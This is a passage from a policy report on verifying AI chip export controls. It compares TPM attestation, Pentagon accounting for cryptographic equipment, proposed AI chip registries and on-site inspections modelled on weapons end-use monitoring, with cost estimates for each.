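The operating system is the same in both cases, but the register ends at 353 instead of 152. With this toy rule, the altered boot loader could report 454 for the operating system instead of 655, which would bring the register back to 152. A real TPM uses a function such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a number for it. Guessing would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

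To check the computer, a server sends it a challenge, which is a random number the server has not used before. The TPM signs the register's value and the challenge together, and the computer returns the signature with a log of the individual measurements. The server verifies the signature and checks that the challenge is the one it just sent, so that a computer infected today can't replay a good report from last week. The server then recalculates the register from the log. If the log has been edited, the result won't match the signed value. Finally, the server compares each entry in the log with the expected measurement for that program.

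The server must also verify that the signature came from a real TPM. The manufacturer gives each TPM a unique key, which identifies the chip but cannot sign reports. When an organization deploys the computer, it has the TPM create another key for signing and certifies that key after checking the manufacturer's certificate.

Nothing measures the first piece of firmware, so the whole method depends on that firmware being unaltered. An attacker who changed it could make it send the TPM the original program's measurement even after the program had been altered.

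### How much the Pentagon used it

In an April 2010 brochure, NSA described how it planned to use the TPMs. It was developing a system called Host Integrity at Startup, which would send a computer's measurements to a central server whenever somebody logged in. Eventually, only computers that passed a check of those measurements would be allowed onto the network.

Adoption was slow. After its first conference on the subject, NSA (2010) reported that organizations were using such technology "much too infrequently", despite a demonstration in which NSA's specially built workstation withstood attacks that broke into a well-protected ordinary one. NSA (2011) made the same complaint a year later. Fisher and colleagues found that developers rarely used this kind of hardware even when the computer had a TPM.

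No public audit seems to have counted how many Pentagon computers use attestation. The best evidence is NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024), which describes TPMs as common in all kinds of office computers. In it, an organization that had bought TPMs but not used them asked whether this was enough. NSA replied that the Defense Department required only the purchase, though it recommended doing more. Some commercial products checked for unexpected changes at startup, but no finished product combined signed reports, device identities and expected measurements to decide which computers could join a network.

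TPMs did much better at jobs inside a single computer. The Pentagon's configuration guides require them for protecting login credentials on centrally managed machines, and they are common in disk encryption. With Microsoft's BitLocker, the TPM normally releases the disk's key only if the startup measurements match those taken when BitLocker locked the disk. Because the computer is compared with its own earlier state, no vendor has to publish reference measurements. BitLocker also shows how a passive chip can help enforce a rule by withholding something the computer needs.

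### Keeping lists of expected values

Attestation requires someone to know the correct measurements for every computer, and software updates keep changing them. NSA's early system compared a computer's measurements with its previous ones and could email an administrator about any difference. A difference might mean that a patch had installed properly or that the computer had malware. Fisher and colleagues called these chains of measurements "brittle" because any update breaks them.

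Listing every acceptable final value quickly becomes impractical. If a computer measures ten programs as it starts, and three versions of each are acceptable, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, acceptable combinations, each with its own final value. With the log, the server can check each program separately against a list of 30 measurements.

Someone still has to supply those 30 measurements. The Trusted Computing Group has a standard format in which vendors can publish signed lists of them, but the NSA found in 2024 that few vendors did. Without a vendor's list, administrators have to decide for themselves which measurements to trust.

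Secure Boot, a related feature that blocks unapproved software at startup, has fared better. Microsoft and other vendors keep its lists up to date. Its task is also simpler because it can accept any program with a trusted vendor's signature, including new versions. A TPM only records what happened, so other software must act on the record. A governance feature would probably need both functions, to refuse bad firmware and to give the verifier evidence of what loaded.

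NSA has continued its own work under the name Host Integrity at Runtime and Startup (HIRS). The software can check a freshly signed report against manufacturers' lists that an administrator uploads. But in 2026, 16 years after the brochure, its project page, *Attestation Certificate Authority (ACA) and TPM Provisioning*, still described HIRS as a prototype not for production use.

Another reason for the delay is that NSA thinks some uses of TPMs could make computers unacceptably unavailable for some missions. If a command center's computers failed their checks after a botched update during a crisis, locking them out could be worse than letting in some malware.

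### Checking the parts at delivery

A computer can load the right software and still contain the wrong parts. To make this detectable, a manufacturer can issue a platform certificate, a signed record of the computer's model, serial number and components. The certificate can also identify the computer's TPM, which makes it hard to pass off one computer as another.

NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) recommends testing each computer automatically when it arrives. Software verifies the manufacturer's signature on the platform certificate, which lists the computer's parts, and compares the list with the parts installed. A reseller that has upgraded a component should add a supplementary certificate recording the change. Buyers should treat a computer that fails the test as defective and return it. Most manufacturers offered platform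 certificates in 2023, though some charged extra for them or supplied them only on request.

*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that the American standards agency NIST built with Dell, HP, Intel and other companies. It checked laptops and servers for swapped parts and altered firmware, both on arrival and during use. Some of the tools were not yet commercial products, and the project did not cover changes to the operating system.

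A similar certificate could list the GPUs in an AI server. If someone later removed the GPUs and left the server in its approved data center, the next test would show that they were missing. The Pentagon can run the test at its own loading dock with its own software, but the Commerce Department would usually depend on the buyer to run it.

### What a valid report leaves out

A valid report shows which device signed it and what that device loaded, but not where the device is. A GPU in Shenzhen with approved firmware can produce the same kind of report as one in Singapore, so a verifier who needs to know the location has to time the signed replies or find other evidence.

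The attestation report doesn't identify the user either. If a Chinese company rents GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, the chips may load the same firmware as they would for a local customer.

The purpose of a computation is even harder to establish, because a chip can run the same firmware and drivers whether it is training a model to forecast the weather or to design weapons. A verifier could also ask for measurements of the customer's own program, which would show whether it was one the verifier had already examined. But the hash of an unfamiliar program does not reveal what the program does. Fisher and colleagues similarly point out that knowing what code a computer loaded is not enough to determine whether the code is secure.

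The Flicker system attests to one small piece of code instead of everything on the computer. This looks like a better model for governance features. If a small program on an AI chip counted the chip's operations, the verifier would need evidence that the right program was running and that other software could not interfere with it. The verifier's list of expected values would be short, and the customer could change everything else without affecting that list.

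The Pentagon also has remedies that an outside verifier lacks. If one of its computers sends a suspicious report, the Pentagon can send a technician, take the computer off the network or replace it. A dishonest holder of AI chips could stop some of them from reporting. A chip that stops reporting might be training a secret model, or it might be broken and in storage. The verifier therefore needs a list of every chip that should report and a rule for what happens when one doesn't.

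### Attestation on AI chips

NVIDIA introduced this kind of attestation on its data-center GPUs with the H100, so cloud customers could check that a chip was genuine before sending it private data. The GPU signs its measurements together with the customer's challenge. The customer can then compare the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values, either through NVIDIA's online service or on their own machine.

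Expected values are much easier to maintain for NVIDIA's AI chips than for the Pentagon's mixture of computers, because NVIDIA designs the chips, writes their firmware and driver, and publishes the values. It can have new values ready when it releases an update. Values for the rest of an AI server are harder to maintain, since the main processor, network cards and operating system may all come from other companies.

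Even with good lists, some reports will fail for innocent reasons, such as an unfinished update. If 100,000 chips reported daily and 0.1% failed for such reasons, the verifier would have 100 failures a day to sort out. Most would probably disappear after a restart, so it would make sense to investigate chips that failed repeatedly before imposing any penalty.

Relying on one company would also require the Commerce Department to trust that company's results. In Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service, an NVIDIA server decides whether a chip passes. Commerce could reduce this dependence by running its own server, sending its own challenges and keeping the signed replies. It would still depend on NVIDIA for the reference values and the firmware, and China would not accept that dependence in a treaty.

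Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed for chip designers to build into processors and AI chips. It measures the chip's early firmware, protects the chip's identity key and signs reports. Anyone can read the circuit design and the code, so a foreign government could look for a backdoor without relying on NVIDIA's description. Caliptra can check its firmware for a signature from the chip's owner as well as one from the vendor. Under a treaty, a joint body might hold the owner's signing key, so that the vendor could not change the firmware alone.

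A distrustful government would still have to check random samples of the finished chips against the published design.

In 2025, researchers showed that attackers with physical access can undermine attestation on current server processors. Intel and AMD say such attacks are outside the threat model for these products. That exclusion is reasonable for cloud customers who trust the data center's operator, but export controls have to account for the possibility that the operator is dishonest.

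The Pentagon also has to consider physical access, since people lose laptops. NSA notes that, compared with TPMs inside a processor, separate TPMs are generally more exposed to eavesdropping on their connections but often have better tamper protection. It leaves organizations to choose for each mission.

For AI chips, the value of a passing report depends heavily on who runs the data center. If a cloud company wants to keep its export license and lets inspectors in, daily reports provide useful evidence between visits with little effort. If the verifier suspects that the operator is working for a banned user, a passing report should not be enough to clear the operator unless the chips also have strong physical protection.

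## Accounting for cryptographic equipment, and registries of AI chips

A verifier needs a list of AI chips and their holders to notice when a chip stops reporting. The United States keeps such a list for its controlled cryptographic items, the sensitive but unclassified devices that encrypt government communications. Named people are responsible for these devices from manufacture to destruction. The latest official evaluation was favorable, although the Pentagon published very little of it. When a device goes missing, the government can change the keys to shut it out of the network.

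An AI chip registry could copy most of the bookkeeping used for cryptographic equipment, but not that remedy. Its records would also be harder to keep accurate, because some owners would profit if a chip went missing.

### One encryption device, from factory to destruction

A controlled cryptographic item may be a complete device, such as a box that encrypts network traffic, or a radio with an encryption module inside. The main rules for these items are in Instruction 4001 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body. The government does not release that instruction, but the armed services' manuals show how they apply it. Under DoD's *Communications Security* (2021), every part of the department must keep an inventory of these items, and NSA oversees the central offices that hold the records.

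A central office normally tracks a Navy ship's encryption box by serial number "from production to destruction", according to the Naval Communications Security Material System's *EKMS-1B* (2010). The office tracks some other items only by quantity.

The ship's commanding officer appoints an account manager and at least one alternate in writing. Both must be permanent government employees, and neither can have lost an earlier job of this kind for poor performance. The manager also takes a Navy course. A civilian manager must do the job full-time.

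The sender removes the key before shipping the box and wraps it in opaque material with nothing on the outside to show what it is. The Naval Communications Security Material System's *EKMS-1E* (2017) requires a commercial carrier to be an American company that can trace a lost package to its last known location within 24 hours. The ship's manager signs for the box when it arrives and gets a signature from whoever takes it to use.

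Navy managers inventory their cryptographic equipment every six months. Army supply depots do so quarterly, by serial number where possible, according to training material from Barton Community College. At a Navy watch station, the incoming supervisor and a witness look over the equipment at each change of watch, and both sign the inventory sheet. The central office also sends its own auditors, and the Naval Communications Security Material System's *EKMS-3E* (2017) is a manual for them.

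Under the Defense Logistics Agency's *Procedures for Serially Managed Materiel Requiring Owner Visibility* (2024), military warehouses and the owners of the devices they store each record every serial number and regularly compare their records. Units that hold the devices also report transactions to a central registry, according to *Unique Item Tracking (UIT) Reporting*, guidance for DPAS, the Pentagon's property-accounting software.

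If the box goes missing, the manager must report it immediately so that the officials in charge of the keys can decide whether an adversary may have compromised the keys. Anyone who ignores the rules risks prosecution under the espionage laws. If a sailor later finds a box that isn't on anyone's account, the manager files a possession report, which brings it back into the accounting system. The manager also records the box's eventual destruction.

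### Changing the keys after a loss

The box is unclassified because it contains the encryption method but not the key, the secret number that protects the messages. Sailors don't need a security clearance to handle it when no key is loaded. Once somebody loads a key, the box takes on that key's classification. Many newer devices have a removable ignition key or a password, and are normally unclassified again when the user removes the ignition key or logs off.

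After a box goes missing, the Navy can give every other user a new key, in some systems over the air. Whoever has the box can then no longer join the network or read new messages. They might still read messages they recorded earlier if they can extract the old key, and they can study the hardware for weaknesses.

Changing the keys after equipment is lost also fails if the new keys leak. In January 1968, North Korea captured the American spy ship USS *Pueblo* with several cipher machines on board. The Navy could change its keys, but John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, was selling them to the Soviet Union. His spy ring operated until 1985.

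A stolen AI chip is valuable for its computing power, which does not depend on joining anyone's network. NVIDIA could stop accepting the chip's signed reports, but the chip would still compute just as fast. Only a usage limit that required fresh authorization would make the chip less useful to a thief, as changing the keys does with stolen cryptographic equipment.

Accurate records therefore matter more for AI chips than for encryption boxes. The Navy can recover much of its security after a loss even if it never finds the box. For a missing AI chip, the registry would provide only a warning and the name of the last person who signed for it, and investigators would still have to find the chip.

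### What auditors have found

In November 2024 the Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General published a summary of its *Evaluation of the DoD’s Handling, Controlling, and Accounting of Controlled Cryptographic Items* (2024). The government has 22 central offices of record, seven of them in the department. The evaluators found that all seven complied with the rules, so they made no recommendations. They reviewed policies and interviewed staff at all seven offices, and visited sites in Hawaii and South Korea that came under three of them.

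That is a good result, but the department withheld the full report, and the summary includes none of the data on accounts, inventories and incidents that the evaluators had asked for. There seem to be no current public figures for how many of these devices the United States has, how many it loses each year, how often inventories are late or how many people do the work. Offices can also follow every instruction and still lose equipment.

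The best public numbers cover military equipment in general. In fiscal 2013, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, an Army brigade failed to report promptly that 15,600 pieces of equipment were missing from its yards at Bagram and Kandahar. The DoD Office of Inspector General put their value at about $419.5 million. Army policy recommends finishing an investigation of lost property within 75 days, but the ten investigations the auditors reviewed averaged 318 days.

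The brigade had to track equipment that included encryption devices, according to the Daily Herald's *Army slow to track down U.S. war gear missing in Afghanistan* (2014), but there is no public count of how many went missing. Army Times' *Army struggles with war zone inventory* (2014) explains that the losses went unreported because officials expected the equipment to turn up as bases closed. The Army had closed 309 bases since 2010 but recovered only 23% of the missing equipment.

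A data center manager who can't find 40 chips would be just as tempted to wait. A registry should therefore set a fixed deadline for reporting a missing chip, perhaps two weeks, and punish late reports much more heavily than honest losses.

Other agencies have lost track of communications equipment. In 2013 the US Marshals Service could not account for about 2,200 items, including encrypted radios that cost $2,000 to $5,000 or more each. Security Magazine (2013) reports that one internal count later passed 4,000. Military Times' *Combatant commands mishandled classified mobile devices, audit finds* (2024) describes inaccurate inventories at European Command, two parts of Special Operations Command and the Pentagon's IT agency.

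None of these reports identifies the missing equipment as controlled cryptographic items. The stricter rules for those items may work better, which would fit the 2024 evaluation, but nobody outside the government can check this without a loss rate.

### Devices that go to allies

The United States also provides encryption devices to foreign forces so they can communicate securely with US forces. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *DSCA Policy 20-74* (2020) sets different rules for recipients depending on how closely they are allied with the United States. NATO members, Australia and New Zealand own the devices they buy and do their own monitoring.

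Other countries must sign a security agreement before they receive American cryptographic devices, and the United States keeps legal ownership of them. American custodians, funded through the arms sale, usually do the monitoring. The recipient has to sign for a shipment within 48 hours. When the devices wear out, they go back through the same sales channel to an NSA-approved destruction facility.

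This arrangement could work for AI chips in countries where diversion is a risk. NVIDIA or an American cloud company could lease the chips instead of selling them, and charge the customer for a resident custodian. The lessor would have a legal right to reclaim the chips, and the customer could not lawfully resell them.

Legal ownership does not help much if a friendly government falls. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Afghan forces still had about $7 billion of equipment given to them by the United States. Public totals do not seem to show whether it included any controlled cryptographic items.

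### What a chip registry would record

In February 2024, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield and his coauthors suggested an international registry of AI chips, with regular audits. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, according to eeNews Europe's *Call to tag and track high-end AI chips*. The Next Web (2024) reports that they also proposed giving each chip a unique identifier.

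*OHGOOD*, a proposal for an organization to run such a registry, notes that most makers already put serial numbers on their AI chips. A printed number is easy to copy, so the registry should also hold the public key that matches each chip's secret key. The table shows how the rest of the accounting system for cryptographic equipment might carry over to AI chips.

| Event | Encryption device | AI chip |
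|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Central office records the serial number | Designer registers the serial number and public key after final testing |
| Assignment | Commander appoints an account manager | Owner names a responsible employee, a site and the ultimate parent company |
| Transfer | Sender and recipient both sign | Seller and buyer both report, and the chip stays on the seller's account until the buyer confirms |
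| Inventory | Custodian checks the devices by sight | Owner reads identities electronically, and an auditor checks a sample on site |
| Loss | Immediate report, then new keys | Report by a fixed deadline, then an investigation |
| End of life | Custodian records the destruction | Approved recycler confirms the destruction |

The transfer rule is probably the most useful one to copy. If a reseller stayed responsible for 2,400 chips until a real buyer confirmed receipt, it would have a strong reason to find out who the buyer was.

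The registry also needs the name of the parent company because smugglers can split their orders among shell companies. Under an exception in the export rules of January 2025, which the Commerce Department soon abandoned, a single firm in a partly restricted country could receive 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a license. Tao Burga, in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, valued that many chips at $42.5 million and proposed cutting the limit to 200 for chips without approved security features. Ten shell companies could have bought 17,000 chips, and a registry without the names of their real owners would have listed them as ten separate customers, each within the limit.

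Like attestation, a registry could not show whether a company was using its 50,000 chips for hundreds of small projects or all for one model. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* therefore combines the registry with a requirement that anyone with many chips register big training runs in advance.

### Repairs and chips already sold

Repairs would generate many of the registry's entries, and they offer an easy way to cheat. An owner could report a working chip as dead, get a replacement from NVIDIA, and sell the original. To prevent this, the old chip should stay on the owner's account until a repair depot has received it and checked its key. The depot would also need to update the record of which chips are in which server, since technicians often replace a whole board with several chips on it.

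Millions of AI chips are already in use, and no registry can start with a complete list of them. The possession report is a helpful precedent. Owners could have a year, say, to declare the chips they already hold, without having to show paperwork for small numbers. After that, an undeclared chip would be evidence of a violation. The amnesty would legalize some smuggled chips, but it would give honest owners of secondhand chips a reason to declare them.

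*OHGOOD* recommends starting with a fairly broad definition of an AI chip, because it is much easier to take chips off a register than to trace unregistered ones years later. A broad definition would also make it harder to design a chip that falls just outside the rules.

### Who would run it

In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. But according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal 2027, but Avellar doubts that even this would be enough. Avellar prefers checks that exporters or independent auditors can do. BIS would accredit the auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet.

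An ordinary database could easily hold a registry of AI chips. If two-thirds of NVIDIA's $51 billion in quarterly data-center sales was for chips at $30,000 each, it sold about 1.1 million chips in three months, a rate of about 4.5 million a year. Banks process far more card payments than that every day.

Most of the registry's cost would come from resolving errors. If 1% of those 4.5 million records had a mistake each year, and each mistake took one person a day to resolve, the registry would need about 200 full-time investigators. At 0.1% it would need 20. So it would be worth spending heavily on automatic checks when companies submit their data, such as rejecting a sale if the chip's serial number is not on the seller's account.

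NVIDIA could run the registry more cheaply, since it makes the first sale and handles many repairs. But it would be keeping evidence that could be used against its own customers, and it could not register AMD's or Huawei's chips. It would be better for designers to submit the data and for BIS to hold the master list, with accredited auditors checking samples of it.

An international registry could follow the American cryptographic system, in which 22 offices keep their own records under one supervisor. Each country would run its own registry in a common format, and an international body would audit the registries. This would work among allies. China and the United States would each suspect the other of leaving chips off its registry, so they would also need wafer counts and inspections.

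### Owners who are not under orders

A Navy account manager gains nothing when an encryption box goes missing and could lose their career over it, whereas the owner of an AI chip might sell it to a smuggler for more than it cost. The Afghan losses happened in an organization with military discipline, apparently because staff were too optimistic, so losses under a commercial registry are likely to be worse.

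Penalties are also weaker. A willful violation of American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, but a shell company's director in another country may never be tried in the United States. NVIDIA can still refuse to sell the company more chips or to honor the warranties on those it has. That would worry a large cloud company that buys every new generation of chips, but not a smuggler who planned to close the company after one shipment.

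A refundable deposit would reach both. The buyer would pay it at purchase and get it back when an approved recycler or a registered new owner received the chip. If smugglers paid $10,000 above the normal price, the deposit would have to be larger, say $15,000. A legitimate buyer of 10,000 chips would then have $150 million tied up for years. That is probably too much to ask of everyone, but it could be reasonable for new companies in places with a history of smuggling.

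Belfield and his coauthors acknowledged that a registry could lead to a black market in untraceable "ghost chips". But smugglers already avoid official records, and a registry would at least make their chips harder to resell to honest companies. It would also help to register chips at final testing, before a distributor can lose any. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, recommends combining a central registry with automated location checks, which could expose an owner who kept perfect paperwork for chips that had left the country.

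### Commercial secrecy and paperwork

Companies would have good reason to worry about confidentiality. A full registry would show how much computing power each AI developer had, where it was, and how fast it was growing. A competitor could use this to guess when the next big model was coming, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to choose targets. Advance registration of training runs would reveal even more.

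Strict accounting doesn't require publicity. The Pentagon tracks its cryptographic devices by serial number but won't publish the totals. A chip registry could likewise keep company records confidential and publish only national figures. It could also divide the data so that the staff who match sales never see street addresses. A breach would still be possible, and one central database is a more attractive target than today's scattered sales records. Recording only the country and operator for low-risk sites would limit the damage from a breach.

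The other complaint is that a registry would be a burden, and NSA's experience partly supports it. CNSS's *Cryptographic High Value Products* (2012) created a new category of encryption equipment with lighter administrative rules than controlled cryptographic items have. An AI chip registry could vary its requirements from the start, with full tracking for large clusters and exported chips, a yearly electronic declaration for a university with 50 chips, and nothing for gaming cards.

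Owners would benefit from keeping accurate inventories of their chips. When the DoD Office of Inspector General audited the tokens that staff use to log in to the Pentagon's secret network, it found that inaccurate inventories had led offices to buy tokens they may not have needed. AI chips cost far more than login tokens, so most large owners should already know where theirs are, and their extra work would mainly be sending that list to somebody else.

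## Inspecting exported weapons and AI data centers

A registry lists where AI chips are supposed to be, but someone still has to check in person. The United States runs such checks on the weapons it exports. In Ukraine, checks on most of the sensitive weapons were overdue by 2023, and the Pentagon caught up largely by accepting Ukraine's own reports.

Inspecting a large AI data center would cost little compared with the chips inside it, perhaps a dollar per chip per visit. Finding enough inspectors and getting them access would be harder than paying for the visits. Where the owner has to let inspectors in, visits could replace expensive tamper resistance, although they would not show what the chips had computed.

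### How Golden Sentry works

US law requires the government to monitor, as far as practicable, what foreign buyers do with American weapons. The Pentagon monitors weapons transferred from one government to another through its Golden Sentry program, and the State Department monitors commercial sales separately.

Routine monitoring applies to everything in the program. American embassy officers mostly do it while visiting a base for other reasons, and they don't have to find every serial number.

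Enhanced monitoring is for items that contain sensitive technology, are easy to divert, or could do serious harm in the wrong hands. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) lists Stinger and Javelin missiles, Tomahawks and portable night vision devices among these items. Embassy staff must check each item by serial number within 90 days of its arrival and once a year after that. They also assess the security of the buyer's storage buildings. The buyer agrees to all this in writing as a condition of the transfer.

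Night vision devices and Stinger missiles cost about as much as AI chips. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) puts a night vision device at $16,115 and a Stinger missile at $48,882. So the Pentagon already considers a $16,000 device worth inspecting in person every year.

### What happened in Ukraine

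In February 2022, most American staff left the embassy in Kyiv, and the US European Command suspended the checks. Thousands of weapons that required enhanced monitoring entered Ukraine over the next few months. In July, American staff began checking some weapons at supply hubs in Poland. The hubs were far apart, and in March 2023 the responsible office had only one American employee and three local staff there.

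Checks inside Ukraine were even harder because weapons often reached the front within days, and nobody could safely inspect them there. In early 2023 an American official hoped to carry out checks in the country about twice a month.

The inspector general counted an item as overdue if nobody had checked it within 90 days of its entry in the Pentagon's database, or within a year of its last check.

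| Date | Share of items overdue | Value of overdue items | Value of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 10, 2023 | 87% | Not published | Not published |
| June 2, 2023 | 60% | $1.005 billion | $1.699 billion |
| July 12, 2023 | 56% | Not published | Not published |
| May 31, 2024 | 12% | $200 million | $2.61 billion |

The improvement followed a rule change in December 2022, when the Pentagon began letting a country at war check its own weapons and report the results. The Pentagon also supplied barcode scanners, but Ukrainian forces had only ten, none of them at the front. In a sample of 174 items added to the database between October 2022 and February 2023, Americans had checked 27% in the neighboring country and 9% inside Ukraine. Ukrainians had checked 42%, and nobody had checked the remaining 22%.

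By 2024 Ukraine was sending full reports every quarter, which helped the Pentagon find thousands of items it had lost track of. But the fall to 12% overstates how much anyone verified. When Ukraine reported that it had fired or lost a missile, the Pentagon marked the missile inactive and removed it from the overdue list. Some of those reports were wrong, since 421 items that Ukraine had listed as lost, destroyed or used later turned up in its stocks.

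An overdue check also doesn't mean a weapon was stolen. The auditors thought Ukraine had probably fired many of the missiles that nobody checked. In their first evaluation, they did not investigate whether any had been diverted.

The Pentagon's records were another weakness. Its database staff often learned that a weapon existed only when someone scanned it in Poland or Ukraine, so they couldn't tell if a weapon had gone missing before that scan. GAO separately found in 2024 that officials sometimes recorded deliveries to Ukraine weeks before the weapons arrived. Items transferred by other countries were the hardest to track, and 30% of them still had no inventory data in the follow-up evaluation.

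The State Department had similar trouble with a smaller program. Its embassy staff made only limited in-person checks on property worth $311.7 million, according to WTTL's *State Department OIG Releases Review on End Use Monitoring in Ukraine*.

AI chips should be easier to account for than missiles in a war. A data center stays in one place, and using a chip doesn't destroy it, so a missing chip is much more suspicious than a missing Javelin missile. But self-reporting worked as well as it did partly because Ukraine had reason to cooperate, since it wanted more American weapons. A company that had sold its chips to a smuggler would report that it still had them.

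### The Commerce Department's checks on chips

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, does its own end-use checks. An officer visits a foreign buyer before the bureau grants a license, or after delivery to see whether the goods are there.

In 2025, BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one of them covered both Southeast Asia and Australia. In recent years it has made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year on goods of every kind. It does not seem to publish how many involve AI chips. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* noted that the bureau's analysts were already identifying more suspicious companies than its staff could visit.

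In China, BIS also can't arrive unannounced, because the commerce ministry arranges the visits and sends its own officials along.

Many chips have got past this system. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

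Some smugglers have fooled inspectors who did visit. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes replica servers that don't work, which stand in the racks during an inspection while the real ones are somewhere else. Smuggling can involve enough money to pay for many such replicas. Constantin's (2026) *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* reports that a man pleaded guilty in October 2026 to his part in a $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers to China. A co-founder of the server company Super Micro denies charges in the same case.

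IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of any given chip within six months, as long as inspectors took account of the size of each site.

NVIDIA may sell around 4.5 million data-center chips a year. If half of them went abroad, one year's sales would require about 1,900 inspections a year, more than BIS makes for all goods combined. At ten working days per inspection, including travel, the work would take about 80 full-time inspectors. At $1,500 a day each, they would cost about $28 million a year, around 6% of the bureau's $450 million budget request. After three years of similar sales, there would be three times as many chips to inspect.

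The inspections are therefore affordable, but BIS would have to hire and train several times as many people as it now has abroad. IAPS proposes using private auditors instead. NVIDIA already visits some customers after delivery and says it will continue, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Its staff know the hardware best, but the company has a commercial incentive not to inspect good customers too closely.

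### Visits compared with remote checks

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, compared several ways to locate a chip. Only physical inspections and timed signals from the chips met all its standards. Video inspections fell short on security. One reason, according to Avellar, is that a dishonest owner could stage the scene or generate the video with AI.

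CSET then simulated the cost of both methods in more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them, one of the researchers told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* However, all the scenarios came from the same model. CSET recommends using the signals to generate leads and sending inspectors to follow them up.

This is probably the right division of labor for export controls, because inspectors can use a suspicious signal to decide where to go. It leaves open how much an inspection costs when a verifier needs one even without such a signal, for example to look at seals.

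### A visit to 100,000 chips

Suppose a data center has 100,000 AI chips in 12,500 eight-chip servers, with four servers per rack. Inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing if 1% of the servers are missing or fake.

Inspectors need to check about 300 servers, according to the sampling formula used earlier for sabotaged chips. Checking 300 chips instead would be a mistake, because they could all come from just 38 servers. If a smuggler had replaced whole servers, a sample of 38 would have only a 32% chance of including a fake.

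The inspectors first count everything, then examine the 300 servers they picked at random. For each one, they read the serial number, look at the seal on the case, and have the chips sign a fresh random number. The times below are assumptions.

| Task | Assumption | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Count all the servers | 3,125 racks, half a minute each for two people | 6.5 |
| Examine 300 servers | 20 minutes each for two people | 25 |
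| Prepare, travel and write the report | Four inspectors, four days each | 16 |
| Total | | 47.5 |

Four inspectors would be on site for about eight working days. At $1,500 per person-day, their time would cost about $71,000. Flights and hotels might add $20,000, bringing the total to $91,000. That is 91 cents per chip, for chips worth $3 billion in total.

If the inspectors also had to open each of the 300 servers to look at seals on the chips, and this took two people an extra hour per server, the inspection would take 75 more person-days and its cost would more than double. Designers should therefore put the seals where an inspector can see them without opening the server.

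Small sites cost much more to inspect per chip. Two inspectors who checked all 125 servers at a site with 1,000 chips might cost $34,000, or $34 per chip. Visiting a hundred such sites would cost about $3.4 million, nearly 40 times as much as one visit to a single site with 100,000 chips. Smugglers' shell companies are also more likely to run small sites than enormous ones.

### What an inspector can and cannot see

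An inspector can count the servers in a building more directly than any remote method can. Printed serial numbers are weaker evidence because anyone can print a label. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, court records from American prosecutions describe relabeled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers. An inspector could not tell which of that many identical servers were genuine just by looking at them.

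The signed random number is a better test, since a replica doesn't have the real chip's secret key. But a replica could pass the number over the network to the real chip in another country and return that chip's answer. To prevent this, the inspectors should unplug the server's network cables and connect their own laptop before they send the number. They should also check a few of the servers for hidden radio links.

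An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the server since the last visit. A broken seal is harder to interpret because technicians also break seals to make repairs. At the repair rate estimated earlier from Meta's training of Llama 3, technicians at a site with 100,000 chips would break about 12 seals a day, or over 4,000 a year, and each opening would need an explanation.

It would make sense to station inspectors permanently at the largest sites to watch repairs and apply new seals. Keeping two inspectors on duty every day of the year, at $1,500 each per day, would cost about $1.1 million a year, or $11 per chip. American custodians already do a similar job for encryption devices in some foreign countries.

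Even a resident inspector can't see what the chips are computing, and an attestation report can't show it either. The cabling shows how many chips can work together on one job, and the electricity meter shows how hard they are working, but neither shows what the work is for or who is paying for it.

This matters more as companies shift from smuggling chips to renting them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes cloud access as a path of least resistance for companies that can't import the chips. Customer records might help an inspector identify these companies, but the data center's operator keeps those records.

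### Can visits replace tamper resistance?

On cost alone, the case for cheap seals and regular visits is strong. At the 100,000-chip site, four visits a year for three years would cost about $11 per chip, and two resident inspectors would cost about $33. The anti-tamper cost in GAO's report, about $6,000 per unit in today's money, would have to fall by more than 99% to match either figure. At a site with 1,000 chips, the same visits would cost about $400 per chip, so built-in protection might be the better buy.

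The comparison is fair only if inspectors visit soon enough to limit the harm. If they came every three months, an owner could break the seals the day after they left and use 100,000 unlocked chips until the next visit, which could be long enough to train a leading model. Visits are therefore a better substitute when the harm builds up slowly, as it does when a company resells a few hundred chips a month.

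Inspectors also need a right to enter. Golden Sentry gets this right from the agreement that comes with each weapon, and an export license for chips could grant the same right. Commerce recently said that shipments of advanced chips to five more countries will need licenses, with an exception for some firms headquartered in the United States, so it will have more opportunities to include this term. Getting access later is much harder. The treaty banning all nuclear tests would let inspectors visit the site of a suspicious event that remote sensors detected, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that the treaty is not on track to enter into force.

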